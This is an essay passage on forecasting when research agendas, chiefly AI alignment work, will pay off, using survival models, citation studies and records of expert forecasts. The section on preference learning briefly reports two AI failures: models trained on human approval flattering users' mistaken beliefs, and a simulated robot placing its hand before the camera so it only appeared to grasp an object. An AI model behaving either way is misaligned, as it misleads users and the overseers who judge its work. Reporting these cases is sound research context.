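If an agenda has gone 20 years from its start without a payoff, the chance that it still has none by year 40 is 20/40, or one half, so the median further wait is 20 years. If it still has no payoff at year 40, the median further wait rises to 40 years. In general, the median further wait equals the time already waited, as Ord (2023) explains in *The Lindy Effect*.

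The mean wait is infinite. It equals the years already waited plus the remaining area under *S*(*t*), and each doubling of *t* adds the same area, *t*₀ × ln 2. For the 20-year-old agenda, the mean total wait is about 158 years if we count any wait longer than 20,000 years as 20,000. Raising that cap to 20 million years gives about 296. The mean keeps growing with the cap because it depends on waits far longer than any funder cares about. The median total wait is 40 years under either cap.

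Under an exponential distribution, by contrast, the time already waited gives no information about the time left. If the hazard rate is constant and the median further wait is again 20 years, the chance of a payoff in the next ten years is about 29%, compared with 33% under *t*₀/*t*. If nothing has happened by year 40, the exponential forecast for the following ten years is still 29%, while the heavy-tailed forecast has fallen to 20%. The two forecasts differ most about the distant future. At year 20, the chance of waiting another century is 3% under the exponential distribution and 17% under the heavy-tailed one.

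A forecaster can end up with a heavy-tailed estimate even if every agenda has a constant hazard rate, because she doesn't know what the rate is. Suppose half of all agendas have a rate of 10% a year and half have 1%, and nobody can tell which is which. A new agenda has a 5.5% chance of paying off in its first year. After 20 years without a payoff, it has an 87% chance of being one of the slow ones, and its chance of paying off in the next year is about 2.2%. The estimate falls because the forecaster has learned that the agenda was probably hard all along, not because it has become harder. Ord shows that if every rate from zero up to some maximum is equally likely, the forecaster's estimate approaches the *t*₀/*t* curve as the years pass.

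This makes it slightly surprising that an exponential curve fits the conjectures well, since conjectures surely differ in difficulty and a mixture of solution rates should produce a curve that isn't exponential. Perhaps the famous conjectures are all similarly hard, or perhaps better mathematics has raised the solution rate for old conjectures enough to mask the effect of the mixture.

The *t*₀/*t* formula suits a forecaster who knows little besides how long the agenda has already run. The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott proposed the same rule for predicting how long almost anything will last, including the Berlin Wall. Caves (2000) objects in *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age* that the rule would give a woman celebrating her fiftieth birthday a one in three chance of living past 150. We know too much about human lifespans to use the rule there. For a research agenda, we may know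 how many people work on it, what partial results they have and how similar agendas did, and any of these should change the estimate.

### Problems of unknown difficulty

Years are a crude measure of how hard people have tried. Cotton-Barratt (2014), in *Prioritising under uncertainty*, and in an essay on the same subject, models difficulty by effort instead. Each problem has an unknown threshold *D*. Researchers solve it when their total effort reaches *D* and not before. If we don't even know the order of magnitude of *D*, he suggests treating it as log-uniform, which means that every doubling of effort within the plausible range has the same chance of containing the threshold. For a range from *x* to *y*, the chance of success by the time effort reaches *z* is

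ln(*z*/*x*) / ln(*y*/*x*)

Suppose an agenda needs somewhere between 10 and 10,000 researcher-years. At the outset, each doubling of effort has about a 10% chance of bringing success. Researchers then spend 100 researcher-years and fail. That rules out every threshold below 100 and leaves a range of 100 to 10,000. The chance that the next 100 researcher-years are enough is

ln(200/100) / ln(10,000/100) = ln 2 / ln 100 ≈ 0.15

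or about 15%. The median total effort is now 1,000 researcher-years, ten times what they have already spent.

The upper limit of 10,000 is a guess. Raising it a hundredfold, to a million, only halves the chance that the next 100 researcher-years suffice, to 7.5%, but it raises the mean total effort about fiftyfold, from roughly 2,150 researcher-years to 109,000. The log-uniform range also leaves out the possibility that an agenda is impossible. A forecaster who started with a 20% chance of impossibility should raise it to about 27% after 100 researcher-years without success, and put the chance that the next 100 suffice at 11% instead of 15%.

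The choice of model matters more. Applying the *t*₀/*t* curve to effort instead of years gives a 50% chance that the next 100 researcher-years suffice, more than three times the log-uniform model's figure. Yet both models are supposed to describe the beliefs of someone who knows almost nothing. The *t*₀/*t* curve belongs to a family called Pareto distributions, and Cotton-Barratt says one would have to estimate the thickness of the tail from a broad class of solved problems. On the forum LessWrong, a reader of his essay *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty* asked why anyone should expect difficulty to follow a Pareto distribution, and whether any set of solved problems shows that it does. Conjectures are close to the best such set available, but they don't settle the question.

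Cotton-Barratt points out that the models also leave out what researchers can see. A Pareto distribution always gives some chance of success in the next minute, even though everyone working on the problem may know that they are nowhere near. In a preparadigmatic field, people often lack even that knowledge. Benja Fallenstein and Alex Mennen deal with this situation for artificial general intelligence (AGI) in a 2013 working paper, announced in *New Paper* by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has worked on agent foundations for many years. They use a Pareto distribution to predict when researchers will have a clear idea of how much work remains, rather than when anyone will build AGI. A funder of agent foundations could reasonably ask for the same forecast.

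### Researcher-years and calendar years

A hundred researcher-years could be ten people working for ten years or a hundred people working for one. Cotton-Barratt's model gives both the same 15% chance of success. If that were right, a funder could shorten any agenda's payoff time as much as she liked by hiring more people.

Nate Soares of MIRI thinks that alignment researchers usually "don't stack", meaning that adding more of them doesn't speed up progress on the hardest parts. His post *A note about differential technological development* illustrates this with a toy model in which aligning an artificial general intelligence takes 1,000 person-years of research. Of these, 900 are split into five-year pieces that different people can work on in parallel. The other 100 are split into four 25-year pieces, and nobody can finish one any sooner.

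In this model, forty people can finish everything in 25 years. Four of them take the long pieces, and the other 36 do the short ones in five rounds. Four thousand people would also need 25 years. After 24 years, they could have put in almost 100 times the required effort and still have no solution. Soares uses the model to argue against speeding up AI in exchange for more alignment research. If artificial general intelligence is 26 years away, bringing it forward by two years is fatal even if people complete all 900 person-years of parallel work in return.

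The numbers are invented, and the conclusion depends on the 25-year pieces, so we need evidence about whether real agendas contain such pieces. *How to parallelize inherently serial theory work* mentions two examples from Soares, Einstein's theory of general relativity and Grothendieck's reworking of algebraic geometry. In both cases, one person thought about something for years, and nobody knows whether a well-organised team could have done it faster. Still, agent foundations seems likely to have more serial work than interpretability, where many people can run experiments on different models at the same time.

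A forecaster who estimates effort therefore also has to estimate how much calendar time that effort will take. It can't take less time than the total effort divided by the number of people, or less than the longest chain of steps that must be done in sequence. For an agenda with ten researchers and a small budget, the first limit may be the longer one, and more money would help. For an agenda with a long serial chain, the number of years capable people have worked on it continuously is a better measure of effort than everyone's total hours. Open Philanthropy published a framework for forecasting artificial general intelligence that treats time, researchers and computing power as separate measures of the effort so far. These measures can lead to different forecasts from the same record of failure.

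### What survives an infinite mean

A forecast of when an agenda will pay off can be useful even if the average payoff time is infinite. The average is infinite for any agenda that might never pay off, even if every successful agenda pays off within a decade, because a 1% chance of an infinite wait is enough to make it infinite. Such an agenda still has some chance of paying off by 2035, and its median payoff time is finite if it is more likely than not to pay off eventually. Funders can plan around the chance of success by a deadline, but have little use for the average.

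Those chances still depend on the assumed tail, but much less for near deadlines than for distant ones, as Hisano and Sornette's fitted curves for conjectures show. They left out waits under 20 years when they compared the curves with the data, so the percentages here, calculated from their reported parameters, are for a conjecture still open 20 years after it was posed.

| Fitted curve | Still open after 100 years | Still open after 300 years | Still open after 1,000 years |
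|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 45% | 6% | 0.006% |
| Lognormal | 44% | 12% | 1.4% |
| Burr type III (power-law tail) | 55% | 34% | 20% |

The curves are within about eleven percentage points of each other at 100 years, but at 1,000 years the highest estimate is more than 3,000 times the lowest. We can't tell from the data which is right.

The sceptic's better point is that the forecaster has very few comparable cases. With 60 solved conjectures, chance alone makes the estimated hazard rate uncertain by about 13%. With four past payoffs from comparable agendas, the uncertainty is about 50%, even if the four really are comparable. Having few cases also makes it hard to choose between models. For the agenda that has used up 100 researcher-years, the estimated chance of success in the next 100 ranges from 15% to 50% depending on the model. A funder can use that range, but each end of it comes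 from an assumed model, not a measurement.

Medians don't solve the problem of heavy tails in the size of payoffs, because a funder of ten agendas gets the total of their payoffs, and most of that total may come from one agenda. On the lognormal curve that Sinatra and colleagues fitted to physics papers, the median paper has about 7 citations and the average is about 12, because the top tenth of papers gets around 40% of the citations. Ten papers picked at random have about a one in three chance of including none from that top tenth. If the payoffs of alignment agendas are at least that unequal, a funder could choose well, see ten modest results and wrongly conclude that she had chosen badly.

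## Is the value of research visible only in hindsight?

The sceptic's third premise is that people recognise breakthroughs only in hindsight. If so, a funder can learn nothing about an agenda's prospects from its early work. The philosopher of science Imre Lakatos came close to accepting this in his theory of how to judge research.

### When to give up on a research programme

A research programme, in Lakatos's sense, is a series of theories with a "hard core" that its supporters refuse to abandon and a "protective belt" of assumptions they are willing to change. When an observation conflicts with the programme, they adjust the belt. The programme is progressive if the adjustments predict new facts and observers confirm some of them. It is degenerating if the adjustments only explain away known problems.

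A degenerating programme can recover. In 1815, the chemist William Prout suggested that the atomic weight of every element is a whole-number multiple of hydrogen's. Careful measurements then put chlorine at about 35.5, and most chemists gave up on the idea. About a century later, physicists found that chlorine is a mixture of atoms with weights close to 35 and 37. Because of cases like this, Lakatos thought we can judge a programme only in hindsight. He also thought it can be rational to stay with a degenerating programme if you admit how badly it is doing.

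Paul Feyerabend, a friend of Lakatos who doubted that science has any fixed method, objected that such a standard gives no advice. If supporters may always wait for a recovery, the standard never requires them to stop. A time limit would be arbitrary, because a programme that has degenerated for thirty years might recover in the thirty-first. Lakatos replied that he was offering a way to judge a programme's record, not instructions. But he was in effect advising journals and funders, since he thought they could reasonably turn degenerating programmes away.

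Feyerabend is right that Lakatos's standard contains no rule for when to stop, but a funder can do without one. She needs to know whether programmes that are progressive now eventually succeed more often than those that are degenerating now. If 20% of the progressive programmes succeed and 5% of the degenerating ones do, she should favour the progressive ones, even though she will sometimes reject a programme that, like Prout's, would have succeeded later. Lakatos worked from famous episodes, which can't be used to estimate the two percentages.

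### Sleeping beauties

Citation records offer a larger sample. A "sleeping beauty" is a paper that other researchers ignore for years and then suddenly start citing. Ke, Ferrara and colleagues (2015), in *Defining and Identifying Sleeping Beauties in Science*, measured how strongly each of 22.4 million papers fits this description. They plotted a paper's yearly citations against its age and drew a straight line from the year of publication to the year with the most citations. The "beauty coefficient" adds up how far the paper fell below that line:

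*B* = Σ (*ℓₜ* − *cₜ*) / max(1, *cₜ*)

Here *cₜ* is the number of citations a paper gets at age *t*, *ℓₜ* is the height of the line at that age, and the sum runs up to the peak year. A paper whose citations grow steadily has *B* = 0. A paper with no citations until age twelve, when it peaks at six, has *B* = 33.

The papers with the highest scores took much longer to take off. Herbert Freundlich's 1906 paper on adsorption, the sticking of dissolved substances to surfaces, took off in 2002. So did Karl Pearson's 1901 paper, which laid the basis for principal component analysis, now a standard statistical method. The 1935 paper by Einstein, Podolsky and Rosen on quantum mechanics didn't take off until 1994.

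Ke and colleagues conclude that sleeping beauties are "not exceptional", because the scores form a continuous range with no gap between ordinary papers and extreme ones. *"Smart Girls" versus "Sleeping Beauties" in the Sciences* (2016) calls delayed recognition more or less rare. These claims are compatible, because how rare sleeping beauties are depends on where the cut-off is set. *Delayed Recognition; the Co-citation Perspective* (2020) points out that the user has to choose a cut-off even though the coefficient has no parameters. About 1% of papers score above 33, the level of the mild example with six citations. A thousand papers, or about one in 22,000, score above 318, which takes something like fifty years without a citation and then thirteen in one year. Most papers' citations peak once, early on, so a long delay is unusual.

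How quickly a paper is recognized also depends on whose citations are counted. *Comparing scientific and technological impact of biomedical research* (2018) calculated two beauty coefficients, which measure delayed recognition, for about 850,000 papers. One used citations in papers and the other used citations in patents, and the correlation between them was only 0.09. A payoff requires use by someone outside the agenda, so how slowly other researchers noticed a paper may be a poor guide to how slowly outsiders did.

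### How many poor-looking ideas stayed poor?

Some alignment researchers take hope from ideas that looked bad at first. In *Productive Mistakes, Not Perfect Answers*, Shimi (2022) writes that he wouldn't bet on any current alignment proposal, yet thinks the field is making progress. Copernicus's Sun-centred astronomy at first predicted observations less well than Ptolemy's. Chemists worked out the formulas of simple molecules by combining several approaches that each gave only part of the answer. Shimi takes his title from the mathematician Goro Shimura, who said that his friend Yutaka Taniyama had a gift for making mistakes in the right direction. Wiles later proved Fermat's Last Theorem by way of Shimura and Taniyama's conjecture.

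These examples are all successes, so they don't show how many poor-looking ideas failed. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 new ideas look good and 950 look poor, and that 20 eventually succeed, 15 of which looked poor. A historian who studies only the successes will correctly find that three-quarters of them looked poor at first. But first impressions were still informative, because 10% of the good-looking ideas succeeded, compared with only 1.6% of the poor-looking ones.

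Nobody has counted the failures properly, but citation records give a hint. Ke and colleagues left out about 12.8 million papers, 36% of their collection, because nobody had cited them. Some were too recent, and a few may still be cited. But van Raan (2015), in *Dormitory of Physical and Engineering Sciences*, recalls his earlier finding that a paper's chance of awakening from a deep sleep falls steeply the longer it has slept. So an ignored paper usually stays ignored, and Feyerabend's suggestion of waiting one more year gets worse as the years pass.

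Shimi accepts that most weird ideas will be "garbage". He concludes that alignment needs many different researchers following different leads, which doesn't require anyone to pick the winner. But he also gives a specific doubt about each agenda and a specific thing it might contribute, and these are forecasts that someone could check. For example, he doubts that infra-Bayesianism, a mathematical theory of reasoning under uncertainty, tackles the problem of capturing human values, but he expects its mathematics to help with agents that have to reason about themselves.

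### Learning from human preferences

The obvious candidate for an alignment agenda that has already paid off is learning from human preferences. In 2017, Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind published a way to train a system on a goal that nobody can write down as a formula. It has three parts, which run at the same time:

1. The system acts, and people watch pairs of clips of its behaviour, each a second or two long, and say which is better.
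2. A neural network, the reward model, learns to predict their choices. If it gives the two clips total rewards *R*₁ and *R*₂, it predicts that people prefer the first with probability *e*^*R*₁ / (*e*^*R*₁ + *e*^*R*₂).
3. The system learns by trial and error to get a high reward from the model.

Christiano and colleagues tested this on Atari games and simulated robots. They taught a one-legged robot to do backflips with about 900 comparisons, which took a person less than an hour. People had to judge less than 1% of what the systems did.

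"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" made fairly modest claims for its method and did not predict a chatbot. It said that communicating our real objectives to AI systems would be a significant step towards addressing concerns about misalignment. Its long-term aim was to make learning from preferences no harder than learning from a programmed score, so that people could use powerful systems for complicated human values and not only for simple goals.

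OpenAI researchers applied preference learning to language models in 2019 and to summarising text in 2020. In early 2022 they reported that people preferred the answers of a model trained this way to those of GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger. OpenAI made such models the default for its paying customers that January. It released ChatGPT, which it trained by similar methods, in November, and other companies used preference learning for their own chat models.

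Product teams used the method partly to make models refuse dangerous requests and produce less abusive text. On a generous reading of "safer", the agenda therefore paid off about four and a half years after the 2017 paper. Many alignment researchers don't accept that reading. One objection is that the method made language models much easier to sell, which drew money into AI and left less time to solve the harder problems. Christiano replied in 2023 that the method had little effect on the pace of AI, because companies had other ways to make their models useful. He also argued that researchers needed the simple method in place before they could study where it fails.

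Critics also object that the method rewards whatever people approve of, which isn't always what is good or true. In 2023, researchers at Anthropic found that people sometimes prefer a well-written answer that flatters their mistaken beliefs to a correct one. The problem should get worse as AI systems do work that people can't check. It was visible from the start in OpenAI's 2017 announcement, which showed a simulated robot that was supposed to grasp an object but instead put its hand between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be holding it.

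Hindsight hasn't settled whether the agenda made AI safer, because people still disagree about what would have happened without it. Whether the method would work on harder tasks was a narrower question, and much easier to forecast and check. For example, a forecaster in 2017 could have given a probability that some company would use human comparisons to train a product by 2023, and people would now agree on whether it happened.

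### Early signs in biomedicine

In medical research, it's easier to check whether early evidence predicts later use. Hutchins, Davis and colleagues (2019), in *Predicting translational progress in biomedical research*, tried to predict whether a clinical trial or guideline would eventually cite a paper. They gave a machine learning system 22 facts about each paper, including its citation rate, whether it concerned humans, animals or molecules, and what kinds of papers had cited it. They trained the system on 100,000 papers and tested it on another 100,000.

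Using only the first two years of data after a paper's publication, Hutchins and colleagues' model correctly predicted whether clinical articles would cite the paper 84% of the time. They compare this with 19% "by chance", which makes the result look better than it is. The 19% appears to be the share of papers that clinical articles cited. If so, answering "no" for every paper would have been right about 81% of the time.

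Other measures are more informative. Given one paper that clinicians went on to cite and one that they didn't, the system scores the first higher 80% of the time, which is good discrimination. Its F1 score, which combines the share of flagged papers that succeed with the share of successes that the system flags, was 0.56. If those two shares are equal, 44% of the flagged papers are false positives, and the system misses 44% of the successes.

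The model got most of its information from other scientists' reactions. Without data on citing papers, its F1 score was at most 0.36, compared with 0.68 for a version that used all citations up to the time of the study. However, *Deep forecasting of translational impact in medical research* reports that models using titles, abstracts and metadata predicted use in patents, guidelines and policy documents better than citations did. So a careful reader may not need to wait for other scientists' reactions, but does need the finished paper.

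Later studies look at whole topics. In *Forecasting novel therapeutic development in biomedical research*, Arabi and Hutchins (2026) divided the medical literature into topics, each a cluster of papers that cite each other, and used a model to identify topics that would lead to an approved drug. Rapid recent growth was one of the best predictors. They tested the model on the topics behind 99 approved drugs, using only the data available in each earlier year. It flagged about 80% of the topics before approval and 65% at least eight years before.

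Arabi and Hutchins also checked 21 drugs that had looked promising and then failed in late trials. The model had flagged the topics of 13 of them too, on average seven years before the failure. They report no significant difference from the approved drugs (*p* = 0.55). Fisher's exact test on their counts (13 of 21 against 81 of 99) gives a *p*-value of about 0.08, so there may be a small difference, but 21 failures are too few to tell. Arabi and Hutchins conclude that the model detects promising topics, not successful drugs. One of the failures was iniparib, and other drugs in its class later succeeded.

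The model's headline F1 score of 0.84 comes from a sample in which half of the topics led to a drug. In reality, very few do. Suppose the model catches 84% of the successful topics and wrongly flags 16% of the others, which is consistent with that score. If 10 of 1,000 topics lead to a drug, it will flag about 8 of them along with 158 that don't, so only about 5% of its flags will be right. A stricter threshold would reduce the false alarms but miss more of the successful topics.

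In *Prediction of transformative breakthroughs in biomedical research*, Davis, Busse and colleagues (2025) report a signal that appears up to twelve years before breakthroughs of the kind that win Nobel Prizes. Willis explains the method in *Making Our Own Luck*. She helped to develop it as an official at the US National Institutes of Health. The team studied 21 breakthroughs and found that each had followed a burst of new papers that quickly became influential. They then searched the records for 1994 to 1997 and found 18 such signals, 17 of which were followed by a breakthrough. On average, the signal came about five years before the breakthrough. Willis counts the painkillers Vioxx and Celebrex as an apparent false positive, because researchers later linked Vioxx to serious heart problems.

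Seventeen out of eighteen is impressive, but the team decided afterwards what counted as a breakthrough, and some of the seventeen had won no major prize. Willis also says the method may miss breakthroughs, but doesn't estimate how many. As a better test, she proposes giving strong support to a randomly chosen half of the signals from 2018 to 2023 and comparing the two halves after five and ten years.

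### Unrecognised or unrecognisable?

The fact that people overlooked a piece of research doesn't show that they couldn't have recognised its value. But when William Hummers and Richard Offeman published a way to make graphite oxide in 1958, readers had almost no reason to expect its later use. Citations took off only in 2007, after physicists had isolated graphene and chemists wanted to make it in bulk. Ke and colleagues found that for about 80% of the top thousand sleeping beauties, at least three-quarters of the citations came from other disciplines. In extreme cases, then, the late uses may typically be ones that the original field was badly placed to foresee.

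Katalin Karikó struggled for years to win grants for research on mRNA that later led to vaccines and a Nobel Prize. That doesn't prove reviewers could have recognised the work's value from her proposals, because they may have turned down a hundred similar ones that deserved rejection. To show that they could have, we would need to find something visible at the time that set hers apart from the others.

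The biomedical studies show that such information often exists once papers are out, so value isn't visible *only* in hindsight. But this doesn't help someone who has to choose before the work begins. Willis's own example is leptin, a hormone that regulates appetite. Jeffrey Friedman and colleagues identified its gene in 1994, and three papers in 1995 showed what leptin did. The signal appeared in the data for 1996, 14 years before Friedman shared a Lasker Award, a leading prize in medical research, for the discovery, but two years after he had made it.

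Signs that appear only after publication are still useful to funders of research agendas, because an agenda usually produces many papers before it pays off. A funder who ignored preference learning in 2017 could have noticed in 2019 that it worked on language models, and would still have had more than two years to support it before it paid off. Such signs can help funders decide which agendas to expand or drop, but not which to start.

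It's less clear that the same signs would work in alignment. Hutchins and colleagues could train their system on 100,000 papers whose outcomes they already knew, while alignment has perhaps one finished case, and researchers dispute it. A burst of new papers also requires many researchers. Interpretability can attract them, but agent foundations has few and probably can't produce such a burst. Fundamental work scores poorly on such measures even in medicine. Hutchins and colleagues looked up four papers from 1984 on the biology of the body clock, work that led to a Nobel Prize in 2017. No clinical article had cited any of them, and the system put each in its lowest category.

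## How accurate have past forecasts of when research would succeed been?

A funder who must choose before there are results can still ask experts how long the work will take. Sceptics say experts have been badly wrong about this. They often cite the same three cases, one about flight and two about nuclear energy.

### Three famous misses

In 1901, Wilbur Wright told his brother Orville that people would not fly for fifty years. The brothers flew two years later. We know about the remark from a speech Wilbur gave to French aviators in 1908, in which he said he had avoided predictions ever since. Orville later gave the figure as a thousand years. Wilbur made the remark after a disappointing season of glider tests, and it sounds more like frustration than a considered estimate.

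In a speech in September 1933, Ernest Rutherford, who discovered the atomic nucleus, said that anyone who looked for a source of power in the transformation of atoms was talking "moonshine". Nine years later, physicists in Chicago ran the first nuclear reactor. According to newspaper reports of the speech, Rutherford was discussing experiments that fired protons at atoms. Most of the protons missed, so the experiments used far more energy than they released, and he was right that this was a hopeless way to produce power. Reactors rely on a chain reaction, in which each split nucleus releases neutrons that split others. Leo Szilard thought of this after reading about the speech. Rutherford gave no date for atomic power. He mistakenly ruled it out because he couldn't see a way to produce it.

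The third case is Enrico Fermi, who built the Chicago reactor. In early 1939, he called a chain reaction in uranium a "remote possibility". When the physicist Isidor Rabi asked what he meant by that, Fermi said ten per cent. People now retell this as Fermi being 90% sure that it was impossible. But events with a 10% chance sometimes happen, so this one doesn't show that Fermi's estimate was bad. (Szilard, who was there, is the source for the conversation.)

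Only one of the three forecasts included a date. Examples like these are also easy to pick selectively. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, a review for the funder Open Philanthropy, notes that people who think long-range forecasting works list predictions that look prescient, while skeptics list failures. Someone could just as easily cite Szilard, who applied for a patent on the chain reaction in 1934, or results that experts expected too soon. In 1955, the physicist Homi Bhabha predicted that people would learn to control fusion energy within two decades, but there was no fusion power station by 1975. In 1957, Herbert Simon, a pioneer of AI, predicted that a computer would win the world chess championship within ten years, but no computer beat the world champion in a match until 1997. None of these lists includes the total number of forecasts people made, so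 we can't calculate an error rate from them.

### Scoring whole collections of forecasts

To get an error rate, someone has to score every forecast in a collection, including the dull ones. In 1967, the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener published a list of one hundred technical innovations that they considered very likely by the end of the century. Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, reports that a panel of experts judged fewer than half of them to have come true in time, though about 80% of those in computing and communication had. "Very likely" events should happen more than half the time, so Kahn and Wiener were too optimistic about the innovations they listed. We can't tell from the list whether they were also too pessimistic about others, because it leaves out the innovations they didn't expect.

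A team of defence analysts in the United States assembled larger collections of forecasts from many documents. In *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013) tested nine attributes of forecasts and found that only two affected accuracy. Forecasts over shorter periods were more accurate, and quantitative methods, such as extending a trend, were more accurate than qualitative ones. However, the events forecast by asking experts happened most often. Fye and colleagues conclude that experts are best at predicting whether something will happen, and quantitative methods are best for predicting when. The experts may have chosen easier events, but if they didn't, their forecasts would be useful to a funder who mostly wants to know which agendas will succeed.

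The first collection had 310 verified forecasts. A 2012 extension had 1,055, according to New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026). In the larger sample, six of eight forecasting methods did better than random guessing, and short-term forecasts again did better than longer-term ones.

Open Philanthropy then paid for a study of forecasts made at least ten years ahead. Mullins (2018), in *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, took 761 checkable forecasts from 16 documents, including a RAND study from 1964 and several United Nations projections. Her team verified 435 of them and analysed 423. They counted a forecast as a success if the event happened early or late by no more than 30% of the predicted wait. For example, an event predicted in 1990 for 2000 had to happen between 1997 and 2003.

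Mullins reports that every method did better than an uninformed guess, and that trend analysis did better than expert opinion. Forecasts for more than twenty years ahead were no less accurate than forecasts for ten years ahead. This is unsurprising because the window for a correct forecast widened with its length, from six years for a ten-year forecast to eighteen years for a thirty-year one.

This definition of success is also stricter than it looks. Suppose an event has a constant hazard rate, and a forecaster knows the rate exactly. Her best single date is about the average wait, *T*, and the chance that the event falls within 30% of it is

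*e*^(−0.7) − *e*^(−1.3) ≈ 0.22

So a perfectly informed forecaster would miss 78% of the time. A low success rate under this rule could mean that the forecasters knew nothing, or only that they had to give a single date when they should have given a probability distribution.

Fye and colleagues and Mullins both found that forecasts were about as likely to be too early as too late. But Mullins measures error as the gap between the predicted date and the date the event happened, which excludes predicted events that never happened. Those are the worst errors of optimism, and funders of research agendas should worry about them most because an agenda may never pay off.

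Muehlhauser, who commissioned the 2018 study, thinks it is hard to learn much from any of this. He isn't convinced by the "uninformed guesses" that the studies used for comparison. Many old forecasts are too vague to score. One from 1964 expected a central data storage facility "with wide access" between 1971 and 1991, which could be true of several decades depending on how many people count as wide access. Forecasters rarely said how confident they were, and often nobody planned to check whether they were right. People often claim, based on Philip Tetlock's study of political experts, that the accuracy of expert predictions declines towards chance by five years out. Muehlhauser accepts that the accuracy of the experts in the study did decline towards chance, but by less than he had assumed when he first heard the claim.

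Most of these forecasts also weren't about research. The documents Mullins used cover population, farming, energy and the economy as well as technology. Forecasts of clinical trials are closer to what a research funder needs, because the forecaster is running the study and the result comes within a few years. Daniel Benjamin, Jonathan Kimmelman and colleagues asked 740 lead investigators, shortly after they had registered their trials, to estimate the probabilities that the trial would achieve its main result, that it would recruit enough patients, and that it would finish on time. The investigators were too optimistic about all three.

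The team scored the forecasts by the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, counting 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. The investigators did no better than that on the main result, also scoring 0.25. They scored 0.52 on finishing on time, the same as a forecaster who gives an 80% chance to events that happen 20% of the time.

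But the investigators were much better at predicting which trials would achieve their main result than which would finish on time. Given one trial that achieved its main result and one that didn't, they had given the successful trial the higher probability about 76% of the time. For finishing on time, the figure was 55%, where guessing would give 50%. This fits the earlier finding that experts are better at predicting whether research will succeed than when. The 76% may overstate their skill, though, because the sample mixed kinds of trial that succeed at different rates. When the same research group asked 137 oncologists about other people's cancer trials in their own specialties, the equivalent figure was about 52%, little better than guessing.

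### Forecasts about AI

Forecasts about AI progress usually come with probabilities and a date for checking them, which the older collections lack. In August 2021, machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt's group at Berkeley started a contest on the forecasting platform Hypermind to predict the best scores on four benchmarks, or standard tests for AI systems. The first results were due at the end of June 2022.

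AI systems beat the forecasts on all three tests of capability. On competition mathematics, the forecasters expected a score of 12.7% and the best system reached 50.3%. On exam questions from many subjects, they expected 57.1% and the result was 67.5%. Both results were outside the forecasters' 90% ranges. On recognising actions in videos, they expected 73.0% and the result was 75.3%. AI systems fell short of the forecast on the fourth benchmark, which measured robustness, or how well a system classifies images that someone has altered to fool it. The forecast was 70.4% and the result was 66.6%.

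This is weak evidence that safety research is falling behind, though some people in alignment have interpreted it that way. It is a single result from 2022, and the forecast missed by less than four points. Robustness to altered images is also only loosely related to whether a system does what its designers want.

The mathematics result depended heavily on timing. It came from one system, Minerva, whose developers published it on the day the forecasts came due. The previous best score was about 7%, so if they had published a day later, the forecast of 12.7% would have looked slightly too optimistic.

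The next year went better for some forecasters. Steinhardt (2023) reports in *AI Forecasting Two Years In* that both results fell well within the distributions he had published in July 2022 and those of the crowd on Metaculus, another forecasting site. Hypermind's forecasters again missed badly on the exam questions. Steinhardt had earlier thought, based on hallway conversations, that experts were even worse than the contestants. He now suspects that experts do better when they write down numbers and have some incentive to be right.

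Open Philanthropy (2023) scored 69 Metaculus forecasts about AI and found no overall bias. Forecasters had underestimated benchmark scores but overestimated computing power and the number of papers in various subfields. About 70% of the forecasts beat the weak baseline of spreading the probability evenly over the allowed range.

Forecasters have also been too pessimistic about some technologies and too optimistic about others. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers 38 questions from a 2022 tournament with 169 participants, who were either experts in a relevant field or "superforecasters", people with excellent records on other questions. AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, which the superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and the experts 8.6%. But both groups were too optimistic about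 climate technology. The experts' median forecast was that machines would capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and they captured 0.01 million. So a funder can't correct expert forecasts by moving every date in the same direction.

More recent forecasts of benchmark scores a year ahead have been fairly accurate. With the AI Futures Project and AI Digest, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reviewed a survey in which 421 people predicted the best scores at the end of 2025. On RE-Bench, the code a system starts with scores 0 and a human expert scores 1.

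| Benchmark | Tasks | End of 2024 | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | Machine learning research problems | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath | Very hard mathematics | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing real software problems | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld | Simple tasks on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench | Cybersecurity competitions | 35% | 62% | 82% |

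The same people were less accurate when forecasting things other than benchmark scores. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have combined annualised revenue of $16 billion by the end of 2025, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion. They also expected 2% of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, about three times the actual share.

Long-range forecasts can go out of date quickly. In late 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel of experts about a benchmark of hard programming problems. The median expert expected the best score to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that a new OpenAI model scored 33% soon after the survey closed. The model reached the 2030 forecast by solving only five of 15 problems, as a commenter pointed out,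 and earlier models had solved three between them. By spring 2026, the panel had raised its expectations of AI's impact, according to the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

Planned Obsolescence (2026), a blog about the future of AI, scores ten predictions its author made in January for the year. By August, AI systems were reaching the milestones 30% to 50% faster than predicted, with mathematics furthest ahead. But they still clearly could not plan a wedding, and progress in video was roughly as predicted.

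We can't tell from people's records on such questions whose long-range forecasts to believe. In the 2022 tournament, accuracy on the 38 questions was almost uncorrelated with people's estimates of catastrophic risks by 2100. In Epoch AI's survey, people who expected machines to outperform humans at every task by 2030 did about as well as people who expected it later.

### Trends and single discoveries

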